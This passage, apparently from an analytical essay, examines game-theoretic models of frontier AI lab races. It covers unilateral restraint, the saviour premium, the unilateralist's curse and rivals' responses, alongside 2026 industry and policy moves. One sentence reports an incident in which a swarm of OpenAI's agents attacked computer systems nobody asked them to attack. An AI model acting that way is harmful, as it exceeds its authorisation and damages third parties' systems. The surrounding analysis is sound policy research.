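Every lab would earn more than three times as much under the common rule as in the race. But each would earn even more by breaking the rule while the other two kept it, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to move at the common pace wouldn't hold.

The lone restrained lab gives up only about a fifth of its expected earnings, because three quarters of the time the race would have ended in a disaster that destroyed them anyway. A lab that gave real weight to the harm from a catastrophe might well accept this loss. But its restraint would more than double its rivals' earnings and cut its own chance of winning from a third to about 1%. Investors who could buy shares in a rival would have little reason to finance the restrained lab.

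Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about voluntary restraint because their firms can respond when a rival breaks away. In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share only once, so the others can't punish the lab in the last row. If real labs can see and respond to each other's moves quickly, a pledge is more likely to work than he suggests.

### A scenario, and a lower hazard

Gan takes his main inputs from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation. These include the 18 months, the three companies and the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. In the example, a strict safety regime would lower that probability to 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would have the same effect, and uses this to set how fast safety knowledge grows. He states explicitly that these figures are scenario assumptions, not estimates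 of what any lab can do or how dangerous it is.

He also runs the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A racing lab then accepts a month of delay if it removes at least 1.7% of the hazard, about seven times the threshold under the common rule. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. The contest also matters less, accounting for 44% of the gap when averaged over the two orders of removal.

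Gan gives no one-lab result for this case, but his formulas suggest that the rivals would barely react and that the probability would fall from 25% to between 18% and 19%. One lab would then achieve about 31% of the common rule's gain. That is about the same share as before, but the reduction is now 6 or 7 percentage points instead of 18.

If the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, discounting and the shared hazard are enough to push labs past 50% research even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. If those figures are right, there is reason to doubt that the contest drives the race, but not that a lab bears too little of the danger it creates.

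The 27% depends more on another assumption, that each lab adds a separate third of the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm's capability matters. If that were true here and the rivals still slowed to 35% research, the probability would fall only from 75% to about 71%, which is 6% of the common rule's gain. Rosenbacke and colleagues' claim that the world would be no safer would then be nearly right.

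The better assumption depends on how disasters happen. If each lab might lose control of its own systems, having one fewer lab at the frontier makes an accident less likely. If the danger comes from a level of capability that someone will reach anyway, the number of labs close behind makes little difference.

### Without consumer surplus

Customers receive 45% of the compute in Gan's baseline, but no lab's payoff includes what customers gain from it, the money they pay during the takeoff period, or the harm that a catastrophe does to people outside the labs.

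The common rule therefore sets the shared pace that maximises the labs' joint profits, which needn't be the best pace for society. Counting customers' benefits from getting better AI sooner would favour a faster pace, while counting the losses of everyone a disaster would hurt would favour a slower one. Gan's model can't show which effect is larger.

The omission also makes restraint look more expensive than it would be. When a lab cuts its research from 50% to 0.06%, nearly 95% of its compute goes to customers, but in the model the lab earns nothing from the change. A real lab could sell that capacity, although customers would pay less for it if rivals had better models.

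A lab that also counted consumer surplus would have a further reason to serve more customers. In the standard mixed oligopoly, this motive leads the welfare-minded firm to expand. Here it could help slow the race, because chips serving current customers aren't available to train the next model. It would speed up the race if customers cared mostly about getting the next model soon.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) does value customer services, in a model of one regulated lab. The regulator moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period, and leaves compute for capability research unchanged. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received in that period. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-hazard case.

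That is a larger reduction than one lab's near-halt achieves in the racing model, and capability advances exactly as fast as before. The comparison makes the policy look better than it is, because the policy covers the whole frontier rather than one lab in three, and there are no rivals to respond. In the racing model, labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive, and the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

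### What labs do alone and what they ask of everyone

Anthropic acted in 2026 as one would expect from the incentives Gan describes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires additional safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In February, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the company's unconditional pledge to pause. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development. It said a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and credibly showed that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

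The newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, dismissed the June version as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. That objection is fair if nobody expects the condition to be met. But a conditional promise can do more than an unconditional one, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Which case applies depends on whether rivals could realistically meet the condition and prove that they had.

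In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The limits on pace were part of the second, which he said would need coordination across the industry and, in places, government support.

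Evaluators do little to slow a lab relative to its rivals, so a lab can invite them in even if its rivals don't. A speed limit would put a lab behind unless its rivals adopted one too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Devor in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*. Altman then matched the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India reported. In Gan's model, withholding them would not change the race, because a lab's research speeds up as its own best AI model improves, whether or not anyone can buy it.

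### The White House Accord

Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

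In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab gains as much from speed after signing as before. Its audits could still reduce the danger if they led labs to put more effort into safety. In Gan's example, if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the catastrophe probability would fall from 75% to 53.6%, while the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75% by taking compute from customers. With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on research, the probability would be 4.1%.

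So an agreement that doesn't limit speed could in principle do slightly more good than one lab's near-halt, which brings the probability to 57%. But the accord doesn't require anyone to increase safety research fivefold, and Gan's model doesn't cover how well the accord's audits would work.

Amodei welcomed the accord but said that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report in the Greek press. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and to set limits on speed. One limit would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Another would let the authorities block training or use when a model's capabilities had outpaced its safeguards.

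Anthropic's own steps were smaller. It planned to try a 14-day waiting period and postponed the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported.

Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much a six-week delay reduces the risk. If one of three labs in his baseline finishes six weeks later, the catastrophe probability falls from 75% to about 74%. If all three do, it falls to about 72%. In the lower-hazard case, a delay by one lab lowers the probability by about half a percentage point. These figures assume that the lab reaches the end of the takeoff period a full six weeks later, so they overstate the effect if other research goes on and the lab catches up.

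Outsiders also can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. A rival that wanted to reciprocate would have to take Anthropic's word that it had delayed.

### A common rule has rivals too

Companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. Gan suggests keeping agreements on research speed and safety separate from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that this would make them harmless. The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) also treat such pacts as a legal risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. A government could remove that risk by imposing the rule itself, but Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown. In China, the *Global Times* called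 Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

A rule that binds every American lab but no Chinese ones is still a kind of unilateral restraint. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's most advanced AI stopped improving. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, therefore treats about a year as the longest delay a regulator can accept.

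With that limit, the common rule in the racing model achieves much less. The best shared pace uses 7.7% of compute for research and takes 30 months, and the catastrophe probability is 47% instead of 6%. The limit may be too tight, because slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, according to the AI Futures Project. Amodei's answer is to tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies have a longer lead and can use it to be more cautious.

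### Handing over the lead

The usual objection to restraint is that it leaves the technology to people who care less about safety. A lab that falls behind loses revenue and researchers, and its weaker models are less help in building the next ones, so a small lag can grow. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company a significant part of its several-month lead.

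Gan's experiment can't resolve this objection, because his labs are all equally dangerous and the danger ends when the takeoff period does. The safety gap g from the earlier race illustration is zero in his experiment, but his formulas allow some rough tests of what a gap would change.

If the careful lab's systems are already safer than its rivals', its restraint removes less danger. Suppose its systems are half as dangerous as theirs, total hazard in the race is the same as before, and the rivals stay at 50% research. The lab's near-halt then lowers the catastrophe probability from 75% to 67%, compared with 61% if all three labs were equally dangerous. By this reasoning, the labs whose restraint would remove the most danger are the least likely to hold back.

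Which lab wins may also matter after the takeoff period. Suppose the careful lab's victory is safe, while a rival's victory leads to a later disaster with probability g. The careful lab's near-halt nearly guarantees that a rival wins, but it also makes it more likely that anyone survives long enough to win. In Gan's baseline, restraint still lowers the overall risk unless g is above about 70%. The objection is much stronger if the takeoff period is less dangerous. With a 25% hazard, rivals that stay at 50% research, and a contest as decisive as in the baseline, restraint raises the overall risk once g exceeds about 24%.

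Defenders of unilateral restraint can reply that 27% of a large gain is still large. In the baseline, one lab's restraint raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25% to 43%. That 18-point gain is nearly two thirds of the 28-point gain from a common rule that can delay the labs by at most a year.

To get those 18 points, however, the lab has to give up almost all capability research and finish about four years after its rivals. A lab that only cuts its research to 10% of compute finishes about 10 months later than it otherwise would have and lowers the probability by 7 points. Even 7 points is a large reduction for one company to achieve, if the danger is close to what the scenario assumes.

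A lab that drops back also has less influence over its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can do more to pull others towards safer practices when it leads, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

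## The view that a careful lab speeds up the race

Some critics think labs founded out of fear of AI have mostly brought powerful AI closer. They argue that such a lab moves early because it distrusts its rivals, perhaps mistakenly. Even if the lab judged its rivals correctly, it would give them one more competitor to beat.

### How the cost of a disaster drops out

Tan models the end of a race between two players that could each deploy a powerful AI system. The player that deploys first pays a cost and, if the system is safe, wins the prize V. The player that follows neither pays this cost nor wins the prize. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D in a disaster.

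If p is the probability that the system is safe, the payoffs are

Deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − cost

Following: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first beats following whenever pV exceeds the cost, however large D is.

Suppose V is 100, D is 1,000, the cost is 10 and the system is safe with probability 0.8. Deploying first is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and following is worth −200. Each player therefore wants to go first, even though it expects to lose 130 by doing so and would lose nothing if both held off. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model keep racing even when they expect a loss, for much the same reason.

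With these numbers, a player prefers deploying to following for any prize above 12.5, but expects to gain only if the prize is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region". If D doubles, the top of the range rises to 512.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster raises the prize needed for an expected gain but doesn't make players less willing to deploy.

Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently. A state that doesn't strike first can hope that nobody strikes, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In his AI race, a player that waits still suffers the disaster if its rival's system fails.

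### The saviour premium

The cost of disaster returns to the decision when a lab thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Write p₀ for the probability that the lab's system is safe and p₁ for the probability, in the lab's opinion, that the rival's is. Following now costs (1 − p₁)D, while deploying first still costs (1 − p₀)D, and the difference between the two payoffs becomes

p₀V − cost + D(p₀ − p₁).

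Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the extra gain a lab sees in being first when it thinks its rivals are less safe. It has the same form as Dg in the race illustration, but it depends on the lab's beliefs.

If the lab in the example thinks its rival's system is safe with probability 0.7, following is worth −300 instead of −200. This raises the advantage of going first from 70 to 170, and the extra 100 is the premium.

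Much smaller differences can change the decision. If the lab thinks its rival is half a percentage point less safe, the lowest prize for which it would deploy falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the difference is one percentage point, that minimum falls to zero, so the lab would deploy a commercially worthless system just to keep its rival from deploying. If D were 2,000, half a point would be enough to reduce the minimum to zero. If two labs have the same low opinion of a rival, the one that fears disaster more deploys more readily.

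This need not be a mistake. If the rival really is less safe and about to deploy, the lab lowers the probability of disaster from 30% to 20% by going first.

### What these results depend on

Both results assume that the rival will deploy if the lab doesn't. Suppose instead that the lab is unsure whether the rival will deploy, and that neither side loses anything if nobody does. Going first is still worth −130, but waiting is worth −200 only if the rival deploys. In the example with equally safe systems, the lab should therefore go first only if it thinks the rival is more than 65% likely to deploy. Doubling D raises this threshold to 82.5%, so the size of the disaster matters again. With the original D, the threshold falls to 43% if the lab thinks the rival's system is safe with probability 0.7.

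Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He says their model describes players that can still choose whether to start racing, while his describes a race already under way, in which each player takes the other's acceleration as given. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but finds it implausible that an opponent would be certain to do so.

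Good information about rivals could help. According to Tan, a leader that can verify its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time can stop worrying about being beaten and weigh the danger properly. But near the end of the race, the same information could make a lagging player rush out an unsafe system before its rival finishes.

The timing of the rival's deployment also matters. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time. A system with a 20% chance of failing now would have a 4% chance after twice as much research, and deploying it would then be worth 46 to the leader in the example, instead of −130. But the calculation that cancels D compares leading and following at a single moment, so it leaves out this benefit of waiting. That is reasonable only if the rival would deploy as soon as the lab hesitates.

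A less careful rival can be the safer one if it is slow enough. A rival whose system has a 30% chance of failing today would match the careful lab's current 20% after about a third more research, and would reach 9% with twice as much research as it has now. A lab that hurries to forestall such a rival can therefore make a disaster more likely, even if it is right that the rival is less safe at every stage of research.

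Finally, deploying first helps only if it stops the rival from deploying at all. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a small lead is unlikely to let the winner dominate everyone else, because competitors can steal a leading model or train their own systems on its answers. If the rival deploys later anyway, and the two systems fail independently, the probability of disaster in the example is 44%, compared with 30% if the careful lab had never deployed.

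These conditions also affect which remedies could work. Tan proposes sharing the prize, so that the loser has less reason to rush. If both systems are equally safe, the players in the example would wait for as large a prize as a planner who counted both their losses would only if the follower received about 49% of it. But a lab that thinks its rival is 10 percentage points less safe would still gain 95 by going first, even if the two split the prize evenly. Sharing the prize removes little of a saviour's motive, because it mainly wants to keep the rival from deploying.

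An own-harm objective removes the premium completely. The lab then counts no loss from following, so it waits until the prize reaches 262.5. Tan proposes a penalty with a similar effect, in which the deployer forfeits money it posted in advance if it deploys without independent safety certification. The lab's waiting does little good, however, if its rival deploys in the meantime.

### When the lab is wrong about its rivals

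In the race illustration, the careful lab chooses its speed using its estimate of the safety gap g, but the danger depends on the true gap. With one rival and a pace effect of k = 0.0005, a lab that believes g is 0.10 runs at a speed of 32.7, compared with 25 for a profit-seeker.

Suppose the true gap is only 0.02. Two profit-seekers would then create a risk of 8.5%, and the careful lab's extra speed raises it to 8.7%. If the lab had known the true gap, it would have run at 19.8 and lowered the risk to 8.3%. Its concern for safety raises the risk here only because the lab is wrong about its rival.

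The effect of an overestimate depends on whether the true gap is above or below kV, which is 0.05 here. If the true gap is 0.06 and the lab believes it is 0.10, the lab runs too fast but still lowers the risk from 10.5% to 10.4%. Underestimates can also raise the risk. A lab that believes the gap is 0.02 when it is 0.10 slows down when it should speed up, which raises the risk from 12.5% to 12.8%.

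Two careful labs that distrust each other can do more harm than one. Suppose both are equally safe, but each believes the other's victory would be 10 percentage points more dangerous than its own. Each then runs at a speed of 33.3 instead of 25, which raises the risk from 7.5% to 8.3% and cuts each lab's expected profit from 25 to 16.7. If they knew they were equally safe, their concern about disaster would slow them both to 16.7 and lower the risk to 6.7%.

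This mutual error gets worse the more the labs fear a disaster. If D were 10,000 instead of 1,000, each lab would run at 45.8 and the risk would reach 9.6%. Two equally dangerous labs that both want to prevent a disaster can therefore act as if they were more reckless than ordinary businesses.

### The unilateralist's curse

People might overestimate the safety of a new lab as often as they underestimate it, but those who found labs aren't a random sample. Someone who thinks a new lab would be much safer than the existing ones has more reason to start it than someone who sees no difference.

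Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse a general version of this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several people can each take a step that affects everyone. They all care only about the common good, but each has to estimate whether the step would help. Because any one of them can act alone, the step happens if the most optimistic person thinks it worthwhile. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them overestimates its value.

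In the model, each estimate equals the true value plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Suppose the true value is −1, so that nobody should take the step. Even if no one is selfish or biased, a single person takes it about 16% of the time, and at least one person in a group of four takes it about half the time.

Now suppose ten groups of researchers are considering whether to found a lab, and all of their labs would be exactly as safe as the existing ones. Each group estimates its own safety advantage with an error whose standard deviation is 5 percentage points, and will go ahead if the estimate is above 5 points. Each group has a 16% chance of going ahead, but the chance that at least one does is 82%. The founders of any such lab will have overestimated how safe it is.

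Bostrom and colleagues give an example that also depends on a judgement about a rival. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might be used to make a bomb, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on one. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

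Tan describes the saviour premium as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the two are not quite the same. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it, whereas a lab with a saviour premium thinks it matters a great deal who deploys. If some groups are safer than others, the group with the highest opinion of itself may also be the safest. The curse is a reason to lower that group's estimate of its own safety, but it doesn't show that the group has no advantage.

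How much founders should lower their estimate of a new lab's value depends on how many others could have started one. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person ask what an action would be worth if everyone else had judged it a mistake. In an example where the true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, a person should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 when two people could act, or 1 when four could. By the same reasoning, founders should trust their estimate less if many other capable groups saw similar evidence and decided against starting a lab.

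The curse can also spoil a slowdown that needs every lab's agreement. If one lab wrongly concludes that a pause would do more harm than good, it can keep racing and ruin the pause for the rest. With more labs, at least one of them is more likely to make this mistake.

### One more competitor

A new lab can speed up the race even if it judges its rivals correctly. In Gan's calibration, all are equally dangerous, and the probability of catastrophe rises with the number of labs.

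| Racing labs | Compute each lab puts into research | Length of the takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan assumes here that new labs don't add to the total danger if every lab keeps the same research share. The whole increase therefore comes from labs racing harder. They race harder because each lab bears a smaller part of the danger it creates and has one more competitor to take the prize from. A fifth lab adds no danger only because four labs already put everything into research except their fixed 5% for safety.

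It may be more realistic to assume that each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger. Gan's formulas then give a catastrophe probability of about 55% with two labs, and a third lab still raises it to 75%. A fourth would make the others race slightly less hard, but the probability would keep rising because another set of systems could fail.

Under this assumption, even a perfectly harmless third lab would raise the probability of a disaster from about 55% to about 60% if it raced as hard as the others. Its arrival lowers each rival's expected earnings, so each rival has less to lose in a disaster and puts more compute into research.

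In the race illustration, a new competitor cannot make the profit-seekers less cautious, because they already ignore the danger altogether. The case against entry is stronger if rivals have some fear of disaster that a new competitor could weaken.

### Compared with what?

The critics' conclusion also depends on what would have happened without the careful lab. The lab might have been an ordinary business instead, it might never have existed, or its staff and investors might have gone to its rivals.

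The results of the race illustration differ across these cases. Suppose there are two rivals, k is 0.0005, and the careful lab believes the safety gap is 0.10. Suppose also that each rival's cost per unit of speed would fall by a fifth if the careful lab's staff and money went to the rivals. The table gives the probability of disaster for two true values of the gap: 0.10, as the lab believes, and only 0.02.

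| What happens | True gap 0.10 | True gap 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| The careful lab races, believing the gap is 0.10 | 14.1% | 9.7% |
| The same lab, with the same technology, maximises profit | 15.0% | 9.7% |
| The lab doesn't exist, and its staff and money leave the industry | 17.5% | 9.5% |
| Its staff and money go to its two rivals | 18.1% | 10.1% |

If the lab is right about the gap, its presence is better than any of the alternatives. With two rivals, the risk is lower with the lab than without it only if the true gap is above 0.025. If the gap is only 0.02, the world would be slightly safer without the lab, but only if its staff and investors also left the industry. A critic who compares the lab with its absence and a defender who compares it with stronger rivals can therefore agree on the facts about the lab and reach opposite conclusions.

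The last row assumes that rivals gain speed from the new staff but learn nothing about safety. People who care about safety might make a rival more careful from inside. If they could reduce the gap from 0.10 to about 0.06, they would do as much good there as in a lab of their own.

### How the founders reasoned

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to Tom's Hardware. Later that year they founded OpenAI with several others. In 2016 Musk wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won, and he worried that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create a dictatorship. He worried about who would control the technology as well as about accidents.

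Fortune (2015) reported that OpenAI's founders seemed concerned about how much commercial interests guided AI research. In its founding statement, OpenAI said that once human-level AI was within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. It hoped to become that institution as a nonprofit.

In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman also said he planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. This safeguard might have prevented some disasters from OpenAI's own systems, but it could not control how Google or anyone else would respond to a new competitor.

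Musk had hoped that OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google (Fortune, 2023). He left after a few years and later started xAI, whose chatbot Grok competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to Hagy (2023), Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligent system that would serve human interests.

Tan cites Musk, Altman and Amodei as examples of leaders who justify acceleration by their own superior safety. They can't all run the safest lab, but they aren't all comparing themselves with the same rival. As Tan describes it, Altman argues partly that a democratic country should develop advanced AI before an authoritarian one does. That could be true even if OpenAI were no safer than xAI or Anthropic.

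Anthropic's published rationale depends less on winning. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. The company therefore wanted an institution that could build such models and still put safety first. Because this claim is about where useful research can happen, it could be true even if Anthropic's own systems were no safer than anyone else's.

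### The critics' case and the labs' replies

In notes on that essay, Andy Matuschak complains that it leaves out the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, all of whom he expects to face strong pressure to accelerate. He says it also omits how the company's actions would affect other labs, and he asks why competitors would take notice of any safety research Anthropic publishes.

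Another complaint is that Anthropic said it would hold back and then didn't. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic claims that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, and the critic says it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. If this is accurate, anyone who supported the company because they expected it to stay behind the frontier was wrong about what it would do.

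Altman's email already gives one reply, which is that somebody will build the technology anyway. In the last table, this corresponds to an ordinary competitor taking the careful lab's place. If that competitor were as dangerous as the existing rivals, the risk would be 18.3% with a gap of 0.10, or 10.3% with a gap of 0.02, and the careful lab would be the better choice in both cases. But even if somebody will build AI eventually, an equally strong competitor might not have appeared at the same time. OpenAI's founders wanted a lab that could rival Google, and xAI was partly a response to OpenAI. If one lab's entry provokes another's, the race could have had at least two fewer competitors without the first lab.

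Anthropic replies that its research is worth the risk. It acknowledges that work motivated by safety could accelerate dangerous technology, but it doesn't want the most careful researchers to work only with systems far behind the frontier. In the race illustration with a true gap of 0.02, the careful lab's entry raises the risk by a little over 0.2 percentage points. The lab's research would offset this if it lowered the risk by the same amount whichever lab won. If k were 0.002 instead of 0.0005, the research would have to lower the risk by about 1.1 percentage points.

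That benefit is plausible, but faster progress can also make safety research harder. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. A lab at the frontier gives its own researchers better models to work with, but if it speeds up the whole industry, all safety researchers have less time to study each generation.

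The company can also cite times when it held back to its own disadvantage. Anthropic says that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. It also generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. The delay shows that the company could pass up an early release, at least when it was young. Together, the delay and the limits on publishing amount to a policy of not showing competitors anything they couldn't already see, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later argument that a company has more influence when it leads.

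## How rivals respond when one lab slows down

A careful lab that slows down restrains the industry if its rivals slow too, changes little if they carry on, and may do harm if they speed up. Published models predict each of these responses. The models differ mainly in what they assume the slower lab leaves to its rivals: its customers, a better chance of winning the race, or the risky job of deploying first.

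In the output models, a lab that cuts output leaves customers for its rival to serve. The price rises, so the rival earns more on each unit it sells, and in the worked example it expands enough to replace a third of the cut. In a race for one prize, the prize is worth the same however fast the labs go, so the rival's response depends on whether the slowdown makes extra speed more or less useful for winning.

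### Slowing from in front and slowing from level

In the two-lab race illustration, with a prize of V = 100, the rival's best response to each speed of the careful lab is as follows.

| Careful lab's speed | Rival's speed | Total speed | Rival's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% |
| 36 | 24 | 60 | 40% |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 16 | 24 | 40 | 60% |
| 9 | 21 | 30 | 70% |

Suppose both labs run at a speed of 25 and the careful lab slows to 16. If the rival stayed at 25, its last unit of speed would cost 1 but add only about 0.95 to its expected winnings, so it slows to 24. If the careful lab slows further, to 9, the rival slows to 21. The careful lab has then slowed by 16 units and the rival by only 4.

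The rival responds in the opposite way when the careful lab starts in front. If the careful lab slows from 64 to 36, the rival speeds up from 16 to 24, because it now has a real chance of winning. Someone watching only the rival would conclude that restraint had provoked it, but total speed still falls, from 80 to 60.

Critics and defenders of restraint may therefore be thinking of different labs. The race becomes closer when the leader slows down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a close race becomes less close when a lab drops out.

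When a lab has two or more rivals in an evenly matched race, even dropping out can make those rivals speed up, as in the three-lab version of the illustration.

### How large the prize is

Gan shows that when N labs start level and one slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of the business each lab keeps even if it loses. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up.

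With two labs, the threshold is zero, so any prize makes the rival slow down. With three labs, the prize must be more than 3 times the value each lab keeps, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. When many labs are racing, a small slowdown by one lab is therefore likely to make the others speed up, unless winning is worth far more than surviving without winning.

The condition comes from two opposing effects. When one lab slows down, each rival's chance of winning rises, so it has more to lose from a disaster and a reason to slow down too. But a month's head start changes a lab's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half, so a rival whose chance rises from a third towards a half gains more from each month and has a reason to speed up. With two evenly matched labs, each already has a chance of one half, and only the first effect matters.

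The table applies Gan's formula to three labs. It gives the value to a rival of arriving one month earlier, as a share of its expected earnings, as its chance of winning rises from a third. (These figures hold fixed how strongly a head start affects the odds.)

| Prize, as a multiple of the value each lab keeps | Chance of 33% | Chance of 41% | Chance of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 1.29% | 1.25% |
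| 3 | 2.50% | 2.43% | 2.25% |
| 9 | 3.75% | 3.46% | 3.07% |

The middle row is Gan's baseline, which lies exactly on the boundary, so a tiny cut by one lab produces no response. A near-halt gives each rival a chance close to one half, which is why the rivals in his main experiment slow from 50% to 35% research. In the top row, mild restraint makes rivals speed up, and even a complete withdrawal only returns them to their original speed.

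Gan assumed the size of the prize, so his model doesn't show whether real rivals would speed up or slow down. His labs are identical, but applying the formula to labs with different businesses suggests that they might respond differently. A lab inside a large technology company keeps a great deal if it loses the race, so the prize is a small multiple of what it keeps. An independent lab that depends on selling the best model keeps less, so the prize is a larger multiple. If each had a one-in-three chance of winning, the large company's lab might speed up when a competitor slowed, while the independent lab might slow down. This assumes that a catastrophe would also destroy the large company's other businesses.

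### How much a small lead is worth

A rival also has less reason to exploit a competitor's pause if a few months' lead rarely decides who wins. In Gan's baseline, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time. If a head start mattered half as much, racing labs would put 8% of their compute into research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49% instead of 75%. If it mattered twice as much, they would put 95% into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 81%.

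Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, call this property the decisiveness of a race and study how it affects how much care competitors take. In their model, two firms or states differ in capability, and each chooses how much performance to give up for safety. The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is the extreme case, where the competitor with even the slightest lead in performance is certain to win. Emery and colleagues find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most of the parameter values they try.

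Making a race less decisive lets weaker competitors, which take the most risk, win more often. It also makes cutting corners less useful for winning, so competitors have less reason to do it. When capabilities are public, the second effect is larger unless the competitors are nearly level. The first effect is larger when each side knows only its own capability, because a competitor that can't tell whether it is close to its rival keeps taking risks in case it is.

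In the model by Emery and colleagues, competitors choose once, so nobody slows down partway through. But the result suggests that whether a rival can see a slowdown matters as much as its size. If a lab openly falls well behind, its rival has room to be careful, but if it falls behind in secret, the rival may keep cutting corners to beat a competitor that is no longer close. A leader that openly gives up most of its lead creates the case Emery and colleagues find most dangerous, in which two competitors know they are nearly level.

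In a version of the model where the loser's systems can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety counts. This is because losers tend to be the weaker competitors, which cut more corners, and because each side can rely on the other's safety efforts. A lab that spends heavily on safety may therefore lead its rival to spend less, much as one country's cuts in carbon emissions can make another's seem less urgent.

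### Waiting for someone else to go first

So far, a rival watching the careful lab has learned only the lab's position. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds that if one firm deploys a new AI system and nothing goes wrong, a firm with a similar system learns that its own is probably safe.

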